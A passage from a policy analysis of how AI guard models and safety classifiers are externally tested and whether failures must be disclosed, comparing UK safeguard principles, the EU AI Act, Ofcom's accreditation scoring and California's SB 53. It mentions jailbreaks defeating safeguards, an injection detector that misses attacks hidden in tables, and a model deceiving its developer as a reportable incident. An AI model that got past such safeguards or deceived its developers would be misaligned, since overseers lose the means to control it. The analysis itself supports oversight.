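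A buyer of guard models could limit this secrecy with one more contract clause that lets the buyer share external results with regulators and other customers, except for details that would help attackers. Vendors will resist this clause from a single small customer, but would find it harder to refuse a government department or a group of large companies. The clause cannot cover guards that people download for free, because there is no purchase contract.

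## Templates and laws that already apply to AI safeguards

Without a purchase contract, disclosure of a failed test depends on guidance or law. American consumer law covers what a maker advertises. At the end of 2026, the British government also has voluntary principles, and the EU's AI Act, the UK's Online Safety Act and California's SB 53 apply to some safety classifiers. None of these requires the maker of an ordinary guard model to publish a bad external result.

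| | Must the maker run an external test? | Must it disclose a failure? | To whom? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK safeguard principles | No, but they recommend using third parties | No explicit duty | Relevant third parties, perhaps the public | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | It must test, but not necessarily on data from a new source | Known circumstances that affect accuracy | Customers, and in many cases the public | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
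| UK accreditation of content detectors (Ofcom's draft) | No, though such tests earn points | Only as part of an application | The regulator | Refusal of accreditation |
| California's SB 53 | No | In summary, if it belongs to an assessment of catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |

### The British safeguard principles

The AI Security Institute wrote its principles for developers of leading AI models who want to stop people from misusing them. They have five steps:

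1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards. These may include guard models, ways to keep dangerous users out altogether, and procedures that keep the other safeguards working.
3. Collect evidence that they work, for example from hired attackers, existing datasets or automated attacks. Third parties should gather or assess some of it.
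4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

The fourth step would have been useful in the Claude Code case. But the first step doesn't require the developer to state how many failures are acceptable. In the institute's example, a policy against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. No safeguard stops every attempt, so the developer still has to set a limit, and it could do so after seeing the results.

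The third step covers evidence "of sufficiency", and the institute's summary has no separate step for results that count against a safeguard. A developer could therefore follow all five steps and still leave out a failed test. The institute recommends letting relevant third parties criticise the final justification, but they can only criticise the evidence they receive. The institute also accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details about their safeguards from some of the parties involved.

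The AI Security Institute's template turns its principles into a list of questions for developers. The institute consulted developers when it wrote the principles and invited them to report back on using the template, but its posts do not name any company that has completed it. The institute's later *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example about a hypothetical developer.

That example does deal with the missing number. The developer has testers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. It combines this estimate with the results of tests for dangerous abilities and assumptions about who might misuse the system in an "uplift model", which estimates how much real misuse the safeguards would deter. If the remaining risk is above a level set in advance, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or change how it releases the system.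 After release, the developer keeps the estimate up to date through continued testing or rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

A failed external test would then have a consequence, which it does not have when reported on a model card. The risk estimate also accounts for attackers' effort, which a catch rate on a fixed set of attacks does not measure. However, the estimate depends on assumptions about attackers that outsiders will find hard to check, and a developer could offset a bad test result by assuming that fewer people will try. The developer should therefore publish both the test result and the risk estimate.

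### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's accuracy rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also list any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. If the Act covered Sentinel, the injection detector that failed on attacks in tables, its maker would have to warn customers about tables once it knew of the problem. But the wording doesn't clearly require the maker to include the F1 score of 0.03. The maker might try to comply by saying only that accuracy varies with input format.

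Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand, and Article 10 requires test data that represent the system's intended setting. Together these requirements come close to a generalization gate, but the provider still chooses the threshold and usually runs the test. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation", and a provider might read that to include a random split of its own data.

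Most guard models are not high-risk systems under the Act. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery. A guard on a general chatbot is in neither group, even though its purpose is safety. Some of the other classifiers discussed here might be high-risk. Detecting cheating in exams is a listed use, and a sepsis alert could count as a medical device.

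A guard may also be part of a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The provider is responsible for the accuracy of the whole system and needs a written agreement with the guard's supplier on what information the supplier will share. The Act exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components from this requirement, so the provider may have to test a free guard itself.

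As adopted in 2024, the Act also puts the instructions for many of the listed uses in a public database, so people who are not customers could read the declared accuracy. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce any serious risks to the public. They must document the results and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. If a maker relies on a guard to reduce those risks, a failed test of the guard probably belongs in those records, but customers have no right to see them.

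### British accreditation of content detectors

The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the British communications regulator, order a social network or search engine to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. To be accredited, a tool must meet "minimum standards of accuracy", which the government sets on Ofcom's advice. The scheme doesn't cover most guard models, but it is a rare attempt by a regulator to set a pass mark for safety classifiers.

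The Act dates from 2023, but Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* records that Ofcom had issued no such orders by February 2026 because the standards did not exist yet. Ofcom sent the government a draft in May. On 4 September, the government published the final version, which may differ from the draft, as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse.

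The draft, in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), sets no minimum catch rate and no maximum false-positive rate. It has assessors grade the developer's evidence instead. Each answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or seems misleading. The score for each objective is

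score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions).

A tool must score at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics and at least 40 on every other objective, including the one on how well the test data show generalisation to unseen data. If every answer earns either 5 points or 1, a score of 80 requires full marks on at least three quarters of the questions, while a score of 40 requires them on only a quarter. The tool must also score at least 60 on each of four groups of objectives, so it can't pass with only the minimum score on every objective.

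These scores rate the evidence, so a vendor that advertised "80 out of 100 for accuracy" would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean the tool was right 80% of the time.

In Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026), the regulator gives five sample questions on performance metrics. One concerns out-of-distribution data and other difficult cases. If a developer earned full marks on the other four, its score would depend on that answer as follows:

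| Evidence on out-of-distribution data | Points | Score | Result for this objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent performance, analysed in detail | 5 | 100 | Pass |
| Significant drop, with limited analysis | 1 | 84 | Pass |
| No adequate evidence | 0 | 80 | Pass |

A tool could therefore pass this objective even with a large drop in performance on outside data, or without being tested on such data at all. Disclosing the drop scores only four points out of 100 more than not testing for it.

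Full marks on the other four questions would be hard to get. One of them requires independently verified results from large and diverse tests, which might well expose the same weakness. A developer could earn only one point on either that question or the one about out-of-distribution data and still pass, but with one point on each it would score at most 68 and fail. Ofcom says the sample questions are illustrative and may change.

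Ofcom had considered a stricter scheme in which it or a third party would run competing tools on the same data. Its consultation discussed how to reduce the risk that developers had already used the test data, as an Ofcom annex shows. Ofcom decided against recommending the scheme, partly because of the cost to itself and to developers. Accreditation is voluntary, and Ofcom feared that expensive tests would discourage developers from applying.

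That is a fair concern, since the scheme needs applicants to work. But Ofcom also concedes in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run their tests honestly or had processed the data to improve the results. Ofcom uses this as an argument against prescribing particular test datasets, but it is an even better argument for having someone other than the developer run the test.

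Ofcom may still test a tool later. It must obtain an expert report before ordering a platform to use the tool, and it says it will consider whether to test the tool's suitability for that platform. A platform that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the tool's developer faces no fine for staying out of the scheme.

Free tools can qualify only if they have a clearly identified owner or maintainer. Regulators of guard models would need a similar rule, because otherwise nobody would have to update the results after the original developers stopped working on the models.

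### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that makes only guard models is almost certainly exempt. SB 53 matters for guard models mainly when a frontier developer relies on them to prevent a catastrophe, for example by blocking help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

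Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish the most. Their safety frameworks must describe how they use third parties to assess whether their protections work. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, so a developer could report an overall finding of low risk without mentioning a bad external result.

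The ban on false statements might prevent the worst omissions. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Suppose a developer relies on the guard in the worked example to block requests for help with biological weapons. If it announced that the guard catches 95% of them and left out the external result of 70%, the statement could well be misleading. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, which might protect a developer that had never run the external test. A developer that already had the external result would find this defence much harder to use.

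California can collect at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined. Legislators cut this maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The ban on misleading statements covers all frontier developers, but only those above the revenue limit can be fined. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fines.

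SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but not when someone breaks a safeguard in a model it has already released. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but these involve actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. An attack like the later one on Claude Code would not count unless it did serious damage.

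The rules on redaction are better designed. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, say what kind of information it removed and why. Readers can then see that something is missing, which they could not always do under the repealed American rule on clinical software. The state does not automatically receive the full version.

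SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. This could expose some suppressed tests. But according to the same legislative analysis, the bill's final form dropped contractors from its whistleblower protections, so employees of an outside testing firm, who may be the first to learn of a failure, might not be covered.

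### Public or confidential disclosure

Developers object mainly to disclosing how their safeguards work. According to the summary of responses in Annex 7, Google warned Ofcom that information about a platform's methods could help people evade moderation and could expose trade secrets and user data. Google thought the risk would be much greater if a third party did the assessment, and wanted that party to prove it could keep the information safe.

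This is a good reason to protect detection rules and working attacks, but a much weaker reason to protect error rates. Google itself suggested that Ofcom align its scheme with what platforms already report under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by EU language. A platform that already publishes such figures can't easily argue that every error rate has to stay secret. However, the figures aren't external validations, and platforms have some freedom in how they measure accuracy.

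Two British child-protection charities, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, wanted accreditation to become a publicly recognised mark, partly to encourage developers to apply. Ofcom refused because accreditation does not mean that it endorses a product. That seems right under the draft standards, which do not require anyone to publish a tool's scores, although Ofcom has to publish an annual report on its work in this area. Without published scores, a public mark would look the same on a tool that scored 100 for performance metrics and on one that scored 80 without adequate evidence on outside data.

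The National Crime Agency, the British police body for serious crime, wanted tests with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal material. It also thought testing every tool on the same data could build trust. Ofcom agreed that the tools would mostly process harmless content but declined to fix a ratio, so any positive predictive value in an application will be hard to interpret. X, the social media company, asked for continuous evaluation on its own platform, much as some medical researchers prefer local tests. Ofcom replied that it can't know during accreditation which platform will use a tool.

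The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American digital rights group, was more concerned about companies that build products on other companies' models. It told the US government's AI safety institute that a developer's guardrails and risk assessments may not carry over to those products. It wanted developers to document how robust their guardrails are and to be given guidance on telling these companies how uncertain the assessments are. This is closer to disclosing external failures than most of the proposals made to Ofcom, but a general warning about uncertainty would be much less useful than the result of a failed test.

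People whom a classifier wrongly flags have an interest in its false-positive rate, particularly if they are flagged for sharing child abuse material. Developers must include that rate in an application, but under the draft it goes only to the assessor. According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 1-3* (2026), the regulator can require a platform to run a complaints procedure for users whose posts it has taken down. A user could then challenge a removal without knowing how often the tool makes such mistakes.
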